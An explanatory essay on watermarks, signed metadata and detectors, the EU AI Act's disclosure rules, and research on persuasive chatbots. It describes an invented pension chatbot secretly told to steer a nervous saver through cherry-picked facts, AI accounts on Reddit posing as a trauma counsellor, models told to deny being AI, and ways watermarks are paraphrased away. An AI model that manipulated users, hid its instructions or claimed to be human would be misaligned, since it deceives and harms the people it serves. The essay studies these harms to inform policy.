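# Provenance tools and the harms of persuasive AI conversation

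## What provenance tools record and what interactive persuasion is

Provenance tools give evidence of where digital content came from. For AI output there are three main kinds: signed metadata (a tamper-evident record attached to a file), watermarks (patterns that the generating software adds to its output) and detectors (programs that estimate from the content alone whether an AI made it). Most of the work on them concerns pictures, sound and video. But AI systems also influence people by talking with them, and it is disputed whether provenance tools are useful there.

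In July 2026 a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell, apparently in great distress in a hospital bed, spread across Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes found SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google, in the file, which confirmed that an AI had made the picture. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark had survived repeated screenshots. The same check works on video. *Videos of people giving their views on immigration are AI fakes* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, explains that the charity found SynthID in clips of supposed members of the public talking about immigration. These forgeries depended on a false belief about their origin, so correcting that belief removes most of their force.

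A pension company might run a chatbot on its website that is clearly labelled as an AI. In the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user types anything), the company tells it to steer people towards one product. A saver asks about moving an old workplace pension and mentions being nervous about market crashes, and the chatbot builds its next answer around that nervousness. Any provenance tool run on this conversation would at best show that an AI wrote the chatbot's half, which the saver already knew. The saver still wouldn't know that the instruction exists or whether the product is any good.

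### How the three tools work

Content Credentials, a prominent standard for signed metadata, comes from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A camera, editing program or AI system that supports the standard writes statements about when and with what tool someone made a file, what edits followed, and whether an AI did any of the work. It computes a hash of the content, a short number that changes if the content changes even slightly. It adds the hash to the statements and signs the whole record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. A viewer's software later recomputes the hash, checks the signature against the matching public key, and looks up whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

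A match shows that the signer vouched for those statements and that nobody has since altered them or the file, but not that the statements are correct. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, go too far in describing the signature as an assurance that the signed information is accurate. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey of the field by the US standards agency NIST, is more careful, noting that the signer can be mistaken and that a photograph signed by a camera may already have passed through AI software inside the camera.

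Uploads, format changes and screenshots can strip the provenance record from a file, and the record is generally lost when someone copies raw text from one program into another. C2PA's remedy for media files is to keep a copy of the record online and find it through a watermark or a fingerprint of the content.

A watermark is embedded in the content itself. For images, developers can train one neural network to alter the pixels very slightly and another to recognise the alteration; NIST lists SynthID among the schemes of this type. Text watermarks work differently. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the probability of each candidate. In one well-known scheme, software uses the preceding words to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list at each step, then makes the green tokens more likely to be chosen. The result reads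 as ordinary prose, but a program that can rebuild the lists can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce. Susser and colleagues point out that a watermark should survive when someone alters the document, whereas a signature should break.

All of this depends on the company that runs the model choosing to do it. Someone who runs a model from its source code can usually turn off the watermark by editing that code, without retraining the model. Companies have also had commercial reasons not to use watermarks. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites reporting that OpenAI left them out of ChatGPT in 2024 partly because usage might fall. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) now describes adding SynthID to images from May 2026 and to audio from July. It also describes extending the provenance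 work to text in the EU in October to comply with the EU AI Act, whose Article 50 requires machine-readable marking.

Detectors need no such cooperation because they look for traces that generation leaves in the output. Google offers businesses a detector that examines pixel-level artefacts, noise patterns and oddities in an image's frequencies. InfoQ (2026) reports that it covers other companies' popular models as well as Google's own. Text detectors may measure how predictable the wording is. These methods become less effective as models improve, because developers train models to produce output that resembles human output, and better models tend to leave fewer traces. NIST also found that detectors often perform well only on particular generators.

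(The names are a trap here. Google calls its public watermark reader SynthID Detector, but it looks for a planted mark, so it belongs with watermarks. The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026) reports that since October anyone can use it to check image, video and audio files for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.)

| Tool | Who must cooperate | Who does the checking | Question it answers |
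|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The maker of the camera, editor or AI system, and the platforms that pass the file on | Anyone whose software reads the format | Who vouched for this file's history, and has anyone changed it since? |
| Watermark | The company that runs the AI model | Anyone with access to the matching reader | Did a system that uses this mark produce this? |
| Detector | Nobody | Mostly platforms and specialist analysts | Does this look like AI output? |

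When a watermark reader finds a mark, the result can be quite specific. The mark on a widelyชared picture of the British home secretary wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab showed that it came from OpenAI's tools, according to Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026). Finding no mark is much less informative. OpenAI's own checking tool gives no conclusion when it finds no signal, because someone may have removed the signal or made the image with another company's model.

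Positive results can also be wrong. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's checker labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* warns that people can cause such errors deliberately, making a genuine recording look synthetic or a fake one look genuine.

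### What origin leaves open

Even if provenance tools worked perfectly, a genuine photograph with a false caption would still mislead, and an AI-drawn diagram of a kidney could still be accurate. C2PA, which designed the standard, warns in its explainer that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is true.

NIST describes a US military research programme that tried to classify the intent behind falsified media, for example to separate satire from propaganda, but such software estimates purpose from the content. Ordinary provenance records do not contain the operator's instructions. An intent disclosure would tell the user what the AI has been instructed to make them believe or do, whereas an AI-identity disclosure tells them only that they are talking to an AI.

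Sponsorship is slightly more complicated. C2PA lets other organisations add their own types of statement to the record, so the pension company could in principle sign a sponsor disclosure stating that it earns a commission on the product. But the disclosure would be useful because the company chose, or was legally required, to reveal the commission. The signature would only make any later changes by someone else detectable.

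### Persuasion in a two-way exchange

Interactive persuasion is an attempt by an AI system to change a person's beliefs or choices in an exchange where the system adapts to the person's replies. An AI-written leaflet doesn't count because it cannot respond to the reader.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, is the fullest conceptual treatment relevant here. It gives three reasons for thinking that conversation changes the risk. The system can adjust its approach to what the user has just written. Over a long exchange, it can move someone in steps too small for them to detect. And humans review very little of the enormous volume of conversation, so a bad pattern could go unnoticed for a long time.

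Persuasion is not objectionable in itself, and people pay for it when they hire a coach. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Both kinds of output are likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rationally persuasive output does this through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output does it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is one form of manipulation, but frightening someone into a purchase can also be manipulative, even if it creates no false beliefs.

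Neither definition of AI output includes intent, so people can call a language model's writing manipulative without first settling whether the model intends anything.

Manipulation and rational persuasion can cause different harms. On this account, the process of manipulation harms a person's autonomy even if the resulting choice turns out well. Rational persuasion does not harm autonomy in this way, but its outcome can still be bad. For example, someone might use excellent reasons to persuade a parent to serve a child a nutritious meal when neither adult knows the child is allergic to it. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on the process, partly because outcomes depend heavily on the individual. Advice to count calories may help one user but harm another who is already underweight.

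They also admit that the line is hard to draw in practice. Suppose everything the pension chatbot writes is true, but it mentions only the years when the favoured fund did well. The saver can inspect each fact, but not how the chatbot selected them. The paper lists cherry-picking as a persuasive technique, alongside anchoring (putting a number in someone's head before they judge) and the use of defaults. The chatbot therefore looks manipulative on balance, though a company would surely answer that every salesperson selects which facts to mention.

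That list groups techniques under six headings: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism, personalisation, deception and lack of transparency, manipulative strategies such as fearmongering, and alteration of the choices on offer. Knowing the origin of a message is most relevant to deception, which includes misrepresenting identity and leaving realistic synthetic content unmarked. It is also somewhat relevant to anthropomorphism, where that creates a false impression of a human being. A chatbot that has disclosed that it is an AI can still flatter users, remember their fears, and frame their options. Whether disclosure makes those techniques less effective is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the list.

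### Who is on the other end

Arguments about AI persuasion often go wrong because people have different situations in mind. The pension assistant is a declared chatbot, so the user knows throughout that it is an AI. An AI can also pose as a human, such as a fellow saver in an online forum who claims to have done very well out of the product. The user then has a false belief about origin, as did the people who shared the McConnell picture. An honest notice would correct that belief and might well end the conversation.

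Sometimes a human passes on AI text. For example, a financial adviser asks a model for a persuasive reply to a hesitant client and pastes it into an email under the adviser's own name. El-Sayed and colleagues count this as AI persuasion when the human can use the output word for word. The client is still dealing with a named person who can be held to account, so the accurate disclosure would be "an AI drafted this" rather than "you are talking to an AI". A text watermark might show that an AI drafted the email if enough of the wording survived, but it is much less clear that knowing this would better protect the client.

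Evidence from one of these situations does not automatically apply to another. An experiment that reveals that an AI has been posing as a human tests the effect of that revelation, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a daily notice on an assistant that never posed as one.

### How experiments measure persuasion

The usual experiment asks people for their attitude, say support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. It then assigns them at random either to talk with a persuasive chatbot or to a control group, and asks again. Researchers subtract the control group's change from the treated group's:

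effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

If the treated group moves from 50 to 58 and the control group from 50 to 52, the effect is 6 points. (These numbers, and those below, are invented.) Without the control group, researchers would attribute all 8 points to the chatbot, including any change that came from that day's news or from answering the same question twice.

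The first questionnaire also makes the estimate more precise. If answers before and after correlate at r, adjusting for the earlier answer cuts the random variance to about 1 − r² of what it was. If r is 0.9, a study needs about a fifth as many participants for the same precision.

What a persuasion study measures depends on what its control group does. If the control group chats with an AI about an unrelated subject, the comparison measures the combined effect of the persuasive content and the exchange. If it reads a fixed message with the same arguments, the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the exchange, which is what matters for claims about interactive persuasion.

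Studies report results in percentage points or standard deviations. Percentage points suit choices. If 34% of treated savers pick the product and 25% of controls do, the effect is 9 percentage points, or a relative increase of 36%. Researchers often also use "percentage points" for points on a 0–100 attitude scale, where a 6-point effect means that the average answer moved by 6, not that 6 people in 100 changed sides. Standard deviations make different scales comparable by dividing the effect by the typical spread of answers. A 6-point effect is 0.2 standard deviations if the spread is 30 but 0.4 if the spread is 15, so the same movement can look twice as large in a sample of like-minded people.

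Testing a label requires another group that talks to the same chatbot with a notice attached. If the effect is 5 points in that group and 6 in the unlabelled group, the notice removed a sixth of the influence. Detecting that one-point difference takes roughly 36 times as many people as detecting the original 6, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. A small study that finds no effect of labelling is therefore weak evidence that labels don't work.

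Effect sizes also don't distinguish good influence from bad. A six-point effect could come from sound reasons or from fear, and someone has to read the conversations to find out which.

### Three positions

People who favour marking AI content and announcing AI identity argue that nobody can judge a message properly if they are wrong about what produced it. Others would rather regulate a chatbot's purpose. They think its instructions and who pays for it matter more than whether it is a chatbot, so rules should limit what operators can tell it to do. Sceptics doubt that chatbot persuasion in ordinary use is dangerous enough to justify much of either approach.

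## The case for marking AI content and announcing AI identity

The most influential advocate of marking AI content and announcing AI identity is the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which proposed the EU AI Act and now helps enforce it. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, a short introduction to the rules, starts from the premise that AI conversation and content are increasingly hard to tell from the human kind. The Commission thinks this creates new risks of fraud, impersonation, consumer deception and manipulation at scale. It concludes, "People should know when they are interacting with AI".

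Knowing that AI wrote a text or is talking to them lets people adjust how much they believe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) gives the aim as helping people avoid overreliance and "calibrate their trust in the content and the interactions accordingly". Suppose ten accounts in a pensions forum all describe moving their savings into the same fund and doing well. The posts are ten pieces of weak evidence if ten savers wrote them, but they are no evidence if one program wrote them all, because nobody moved any savings. The words are identical in both cases, so the reader needs to know where they came from.

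Machine-readable marks also help platforms and newspapers, which can scan far more files than any human could inspect. The Commission expects very large platforms to use the marks to find and label AI-made disinformation. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Ashley Casovan, who works on AI governance at the professional association IAPP, thinks few people grasp how big a change it would be to see a verified symbol instead of making an educated guess about whether something is AI-generated.

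Rules about origin also apply equally to true and false statements and to every political side, so no official has to decide which arguments a machine may make. Watermarking also seems to have little effect on the quality of a model's answers. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports no effect on the quality of the company's Claude models in internal tests. Google DeepMind, which developed the technique, served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in their ratings.

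### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act imposes four duties, some on providers and some on deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, which can be the same company, uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes.

| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
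| 50(1) | Provider | Design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI | The AI is obvious |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect their origin | Standard editing, such as spell-checking, and minor alterations |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when a system infers their emotions, or sorts them into categories, from biometric data | None of general use |
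| 50(4) | Deployer | Visibly label deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Text that a human has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for; lighter labels for evident art or satire |

All four also have exceptions for lawful crime-fighting. The information must reach people clearly, and no later than their first interaction or exposure.

If the pension company had the steering chatbot built and runs it under its own brand, it would count as a provider and would have to make sure savers know they are talking to an AI. But the duty on emotion recognition would not cover the chatbot's use of the saver's nervousness, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the saver revealed it in typed messages.

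Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, but their providers got no extra time to start telling people that they were talking to an AI. The full set of duties has therefore applied for only a few days, too short a time to show whether it reduces harm. Nobody has to mark older content retroactively, but AI text from before August needs a label if someone publishes it later. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The guidelines, dated 20 July, are the Commission's reading of the law and do not bind the courts.

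Companies can follow a voluntary code for marking and labelling, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which independent experts wrote and which came out on 10 June. The European Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have since assessed it as adequate, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Anthropic counts around 190 signatories, and the Commission names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them.

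Bontcheva and colleagues argue that no single technique is good enough for most content that can spread online. Signatories therefore add both signed metadata and a watermark to images, audio, video and formatted documents, so that one may survive if the other doesn't. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark, and passages of up to 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) need no mark. Signatories must also provide a checker for their marks, usually for free. They may restrict the plain-text checker to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because its results are less reliable. Detectors are optional because the experts did not consider them mature enough to meet the legal standard.

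Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their separate watermark readers work together, for instance by adding to the content a public signpost that identifies which reader software should use.

### When a chatbot must identify itself

The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI applies to systems intended to interact directly with them. The European Commission interprets this to mean AI systems that have a genuine two-way exchange with a human through direct contact, typically in real time or close to it. An ordinary out-of-office reply doesn't count because it isn't an AI system. AI companions, customer-service chatbots and social-media bots qualify, as do AI agents that book or negotiate for someone. These agents should also disclose whom they are acting for.

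AI text that a human passes on does not count as direct interaction, so customer-service staff who use an AI tool to help them write need not tell the customer. To keep companies from abusing this exclusion, the Commission says that the possibility of an employee stepping in does not remove the duty to disclose. In a conversation that mixes human and AI writing, the AI-written parts must be disclosed unless a human, as the main person in the exchange, has properly reviewed and sent them.

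Even so, a financial adviser who pastes a model's reply into an email doesn't have to tell the client, provided the adviser has reviewed it. The labelling duty doesn't apply either, because private correspondence is not published text. The Commission gives a consultant's AI-edited advice to a client as an example of text that needs no label. The only remaining sign is the hidden watermark, which the email may be too short to contain and the client has no particular reason to look for.

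Providers can skip the notice when it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases where almost no doubt remains. It would cover a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a public helpdesk chatbot. Providers cannot use a hidden watermark in place of a notice that the user can see or hear.

One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including financial, legal and health advice, conversations with children or other vulnerable people, and AI companions that users may become attached to. A system must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. The Commission acknowledges a trade-off, because people start to ignore notices that appear too often. Article 50(1) would require the pension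 chatbot to announce that it is an AI, probably repeatedly, but not to reveal that it had instructions to favour one product.

American state law is patchier. California's bot law, in effect since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Unlike Article 50, it depends on intent. Since January 2026, California has also required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI where a reasonable person would be misled, and to remind users known to be minors at least every three hours. New York requires AI companions to give reminders every three hours to adults too. In Utah, a business using generative AI with consumers must generally disclose this when someone clearly asks. The marking rules in California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators postponed to 2 August 2026, cover images, video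 and audio from systems with more than a million monthly users, but not text.

### Which harms depend on a hidden origin

Provenance tools and identity notices can prevent a harm only if it depends on a false belief about origin and they correct that belief in time. Those that need the perpetrator's cooperation won't work against fraudsters, who won't cooperate.

| Harm | Does it need a false belief about origin? | Can anyone check before the harm? | Must the perpetrator cooperate? |
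|---|---|---|---|
| Forged video or audio | Usually | Yes, if a platform reads the mark early | Not if the forger used a service that adds marks |
| False news article | Partly | Sometimes, for experts | Yes for the label, no for a watermark |
| Sexual deepfake | Mostly not | Yes, but the main harm remains | Not if a service added the mark |
| Cloned voice on the phone | Yes | Rarely, with today's phones | In practice, yes |
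| Romance scam | Partly | Photographs yes, messages seldom | Yes for a notice, not always for marks on photographs |
| Undisclosed bots in a forum | Largely | With difficulty | Yes for a notice, not always for a watermark |

Provenance tools work best on forged recordings. The image generator had already marked the McConnell picture, so its maker did not have to cooperate. But the picture spread before Snopes checked it, and the law does little to speed up such checks. The European Commission interprets "first exposure" to a hidden mark as the moment when someone who wants to verify the content opens the checking tool, which a person who suspects nothing will not do. Early warning therefore depends on platforms. The AI Act only encourages them to preserve marks, although the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to manage risks from such content.

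The forger might not have owed anyone a visible label either. The labelling duty excludes purely personal use, and the Commission's examples of personal use include making deepfakes and spreading them on social media. Labels may well help when they do appear. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence, summarised by Uuk, that engagement drops significantly once people know that media is AI-generated. Lower engagement slows the spread, though it doesn't necessarily mean that people believe the media less.

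The case for labeling is weaker for false news articles, since a lie about the town council is just as false when a human writes it. Readers can still learn from the label that perhaps no reporter attended the meeting. A publisher can avoid the label by taking editorial responsibility and having a human review the substance, which must include fact-checking. But a propagandist can falsely claim to have done this.

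A hidden watermark doesn't rely on the publisher's honesty, but it reveals little about how AI was used. According to Anthropic, it shows only that Claude was likely involved at some point, and even a translation by Claude carries it. (The Commission counts translation as standard editing, which needs no mark.) A careful reporter's article translated by Claude would therefore carry the same signal as a fabricated story written by Claude. The watermark is also weaker in factual passages, because the model has fewer words to choose from without making a mistake.

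The harm of sexual deepfakes depends little on whether viewers are deceived. The person depicted is humiliated and loses control of their own image even when every viewer knows that it is synthetic. Proof of origin could help if a blackmailer threatened to pass the picture off as real, but it would not prevent the main injury. Under EU law, labelling an image does not affect whether it is illegal. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that since 2 December the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark content.

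The remaining harms happen in conversation, where provenance tools supposedly do nothing.

Phone fraud with a cloned voice works only if the victim is mistaken about who is speaking. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive received messages, and then a call, apparently from the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a confidential deal. The voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent and could hold a conversation. The executive became suspicious and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. This was one failed attempt, so it is little evidence of how often such calls succeed. In a better-known fraud, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video meeting with fake colleagues. That case is weaker evidence about live conversation, because Hong Kong police believed the criminals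 had prepared the footage in advance.

A personal question exposed the Ferrari impersonation without any provenance tool. Evidence that the voice was synthetic would have worked just as well, because the real Vigna had no reason to call through a voice generator, but ordinary phones don't check for it. The duty to announce an AI might not apply, since the caller may have been a human using voice-changing software, though the software's provider would still have to mark the audio.

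The victim of a romance scam believes in a person who does not exist and in affection that nobody feels. Human fraudsters ran these scams long before chatbots, so the crime does not require a hidden AI. But when an AI writes the love letters, a notice saying so would put most people off. These scams also unfold over weeks, which leaves time to check. A worried relative could run the supposed lover's photographs through a watermark reader. The messages are harder to check, because many are too short to need a watermark and a fraudster may paste them in by hand. A fraudster who builds a chatbot to write them becomes its provider, so any legal duty to add the notice would depend on the criminal's compliance.

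The best-documented case of undisclosed AI persuasion took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For about four months in 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without telling anyone. One account posed as a trauma counsellor and another as a male survivor of rape. For some comments, the researchers used a second model to infer the other person's age, gender and politics from their posting history and tailor the reply to them. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025.

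In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their comments earned "deltas", which users award to replies that change their view, three to six times as often as human comments did. This figure needs some caution because the researchers decided not to publish after the outcry, and a delta is a looser measure than a before-and-after questionnaire. More importantly for disclosure, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from concealment, because nobody received the same comments with an AI label.

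Still, some of it very plausibly did. Anyone who gave weight to the counsellor's professional experience believed the counsellor was real. A truthful notice would have removed that reason for agreeing, even if it left the rest of the argument intact. The Zurich experiment can't show whether a notice weakens an argument that makes no such claims. But it is too strong to say that knowing the origin does nothing against interactive persuasion.

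It is less clear that Article 50 would have required a notice had it applied then. The European Commission lists social-media bots among the systems it covers, but the Zurich researchers said they had reviewed each comment by hand before posting it, which brings the case close to the exclusion for text that humans relay. The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A political consultancy couldn't rely on the research exclusion, but it could pay people to read each comment before posting it. A court might have to decide how much reading counts as proper review.

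### How well the marks hold

The main objection to marking published content is that marks can be removed, and that the people with the most reason to remove them are the ones marking is meant to catch.

Whether a text watermark is removed depends mostly on how much of the text someone rewrites. Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several next words would work equally well, SynthID-Text chooses among them using a secret key and the few preceding words, rather than an ordinary random number or the green and red lists of the older scheme. A checker with the key can then test whether the words match the choices the key would have produced. Changing one word spoils the match at that word and at the next few, because their choices depended on it.

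Suppose, as a simplification, that each word choice depends on the four preceding words and that an editor changes words at random. A match then survives only if all five words do. Changing 10% of the words leaves 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the pattern, and changing 30% leaves about 17%. Because random variation averages out slowly as a text gets longer, the lightly edited text must be about three times as long as an unedited one, and the heavily edited text about 35 times as long, for a check to be equally reliable.

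Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Jonas Geiping, who studies watermarking at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, told Search Engine Journal that only some paraphrases remove a watermark, and that removing one from a long document takes more than light editing. The same article mentions free tools that have already got past SynthID. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, notes that another model without a watermark could do the rewriting, though the prose might be worse. Any loss of quality should shrink as freely available models write better.

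Bontcheva and colleagues require marks on pictures and sound to withstand ordinary handling as far as is technically feasible, including cropping, screenshots and playing a recording into a microphone. Signatories must also test marks against deliberate attacks, such as having another AI model regenerate the file. These requirements don't show that current marks pass. The McConnell watermark's survival is encouraging evidence that marks can withstand careless sharing, but it is little evidence of how they would fare against an expert attacker.

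Open models are arguably the bigger gap, because their output may have no mark to remove. Article 50 applies to complete AI systems released under open-source licences, but not to free components, including models that others build into their own systems. The European Commission only encourages the developers of these components to add marks. A criminal who builds a voice cloner from them is legally required to mark its output, but can be expected not to comply.

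Supporters of marking reply that partial coverage still helps. Many people who make fakes use whichever popular service is at hand, and the companies behind many of those services have signed the Code. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple and the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs among the companies Google is working with on transparency.

When only some forgeries are marked, the share that platforms catch is the product of several fractions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of forged pictures come from services that add marks, that 80% of those marks survive, and that platforms check half of all uploads. Platforms would then catch 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 28%, of the forgeries. Making the marks indestructible would raise that 28% to 35%, while checking every upload would raise it to 56%. If anything like this holds in practice, the debate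 should focus less on whether marks can be removed and more on how many uploads platforms check.

The optimistic reading has two problems. As marks become common, people may start to treat unmarked content as genuine, which would make the remaining forgeries more convincing. Those forgeries will also come disproportionately from people who intend to deceive. A professional voice-cloning gang loses little by choosing a model that doesn't mark its output, and its victim on the phone won't run a checker.

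## The case for regulating a chatbot's purpose instead of its origin

A label may be useful to someone scrolling through a feed, who often can't tell whether an AI made a picture or a post, but someone who opens the chatbot on a pension company's website already knows it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) argue that lawmakers missed this difference when they based chatbot rules on debates about labelling content on online platforms, where the worry was whether material was authentic and factual. They think this is probably the wrong template, and want rules to address a chatbot's purpose as well as the fact that it is an AI.

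The argument behind this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Provenance tools and AI-identity disclosures tell people where words came from.
2. People who use a declared chatbot already know that.
3. The chatbot's influence comes from the goal its operator sets, the facts it selects and the way it adapts to replies.
4. So telling people where the words came from leaves the influence untouched.

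Premise 1 is reasonable to accept, given what the tools record. The other two are claims about people and chatbots that could be false.

### How a chatbot with a goal persuades

Louis Rosenberg, who founded several virtual-reality and AI companies, calls the danger the "AI Manipulation Problem" in an essay for the think tank CEPA. He compares the chatbot to a salesperson, who gets the customer talking, notices hesitation and changes tactics rather than handing over a fixed list of arguments.

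Suppose the pension company's system prompt tells its chatbot to recommend the company's Harbour fund, to acknowledge worries before answering them, and to keep these instructions secret. (The fund, the figures and the conversation are invented.)

A saver called Ruth writes that she has £40,000 in an old workplace pension and wonders whether to move it. The chatbot asks what worries her most about her current fund. "Crashes," she answers. "I hardly slept in 2020." The chatbot uses her answer to choose which of Harbour's features to mention. "That's understandable," it replies. "Harbour fell by less than the market that year and had recovered within twelve months." This is true, but the chatbot leaves out that Harbour has lagged behind the market in most years since.

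Ruth then objects: "Aren't the charges higher?" The chatbot agrees, then reframes the cost: "They are, by 0.4 percentage points. On your savings that's about £13 a month, which many people find worth paying for steadier returns." The arithmetic is correct, but if her investments would otherwise grow by 5% a year, the extra charge would leave her about £7,800 worse off after 20 years. If she had objected to the paperwork instead, the chatbot would have offered to help with it.

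A banner reading "You are talking to an AI" would not have corrected any mistake of Ruth's, even if it had stayed on her screen throughout. An intent disclosure would have given her a reason to ask what the chatbot was leaving out.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) gave real chatbots very similar instructions in experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and published the prompts. In Canada and Poland, the standard prompt included the voter's preferred candidate, how strongly the voter preferred that candidate, and the issue the voter cared about. It instructed the model to begin by gently acknowledging the voter's views, then to promote one candidate and counter any concerns. One American worried about open borders got a reply that expressed understanding, denied that Kamala Harris wanted open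 borders, and then presented her policy as matching the voter's own belief in legal immigration. Another reply, which argued for Donald Trump, offered to explore why the voter's ballot "might not significantly impact the outcome", an offer that an AI label would not have explained.

### Whether users already know

Users of an openly declared chatbot seem to know that it is one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked 1,500 British adults whom they had just talked with, and 98–99% of every group, including the one that saw no label, said an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label. Participants typed into a chat window in an online survey, so the figures are weak evidence about other settings, such as phone calls.

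However, a notice might still make people more careful by reminding them of what they already know. The evidence so far favours regulating a chatbot's purpose. In the same experiment, an AI label made practically no difference to the chatbot's effect, while revealing its instructions roughly halved that effect.

The argument fails when an AI poses as a human, as the fake trauma counsellor did in the Zurich experiment on Reddit. Premise 2 is then false, and some of the AI's influence depends on the person's mistaken belief that it is human. Asking whether it is an AI doesn't reliably correct that belief. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether text and voice models admit to being AI when someone asks. They often did under ordinary instructions, but much less often when told to play a human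 character, and an instruction never to admit it could suppress disclosure almost entirely.

Gausen and colleagues want developers to build an honest answer about whether it is human into the model itself, because a company that deploys the model can leave out a disclosure banner. Under their proposal, an AI companion could still answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because that question asks about a role, but not to "Are you a human?" A law that covered only purpose would give up this protection. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept this, and propose intent disclosure in addition to the AI notice rather than in place of it.

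### Where the influence comes from

Much of the best evidence on premise 3 comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). Across three experiments, they recorded 76,977 participations by 42,357 British adults. They used the usual before-and-after design, with a 0–100 scale. Most people talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

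The researchers randomly varied the model, its training and its strategy so they could measure the effect of each. They used AI software to extract 466,769 checkable claims from more than 91,000 conversations and rate their accuracy. In a test sample, the software's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

| What the researchers compared | Difference in persuasion (points out of 100) |
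|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 and a 200-word message by the same model | +3.6 |
| A newer and an older version of GPT-4o, of the same size | +3.5 |
| Open models with and without software that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies | +2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence and a plain instruction to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Models trained with ten times as much computation | +1.6 |
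| Models with and without personal information about the user | +0.4 |

The instruction to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion that the researchers' choices produced. Some methods that have worked well for human persuaders did worse than the plain instruction, including "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before arguing.

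Giving the models personal information added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no single method of personalizing added more than one point. The models received people's initial attitudes and their reasons for them, and in some versions their age, party and other details. But even a model without this information could respond to whatever the person typed, so the result shows only that a profile adds little to the persuasive effect of a conversation.

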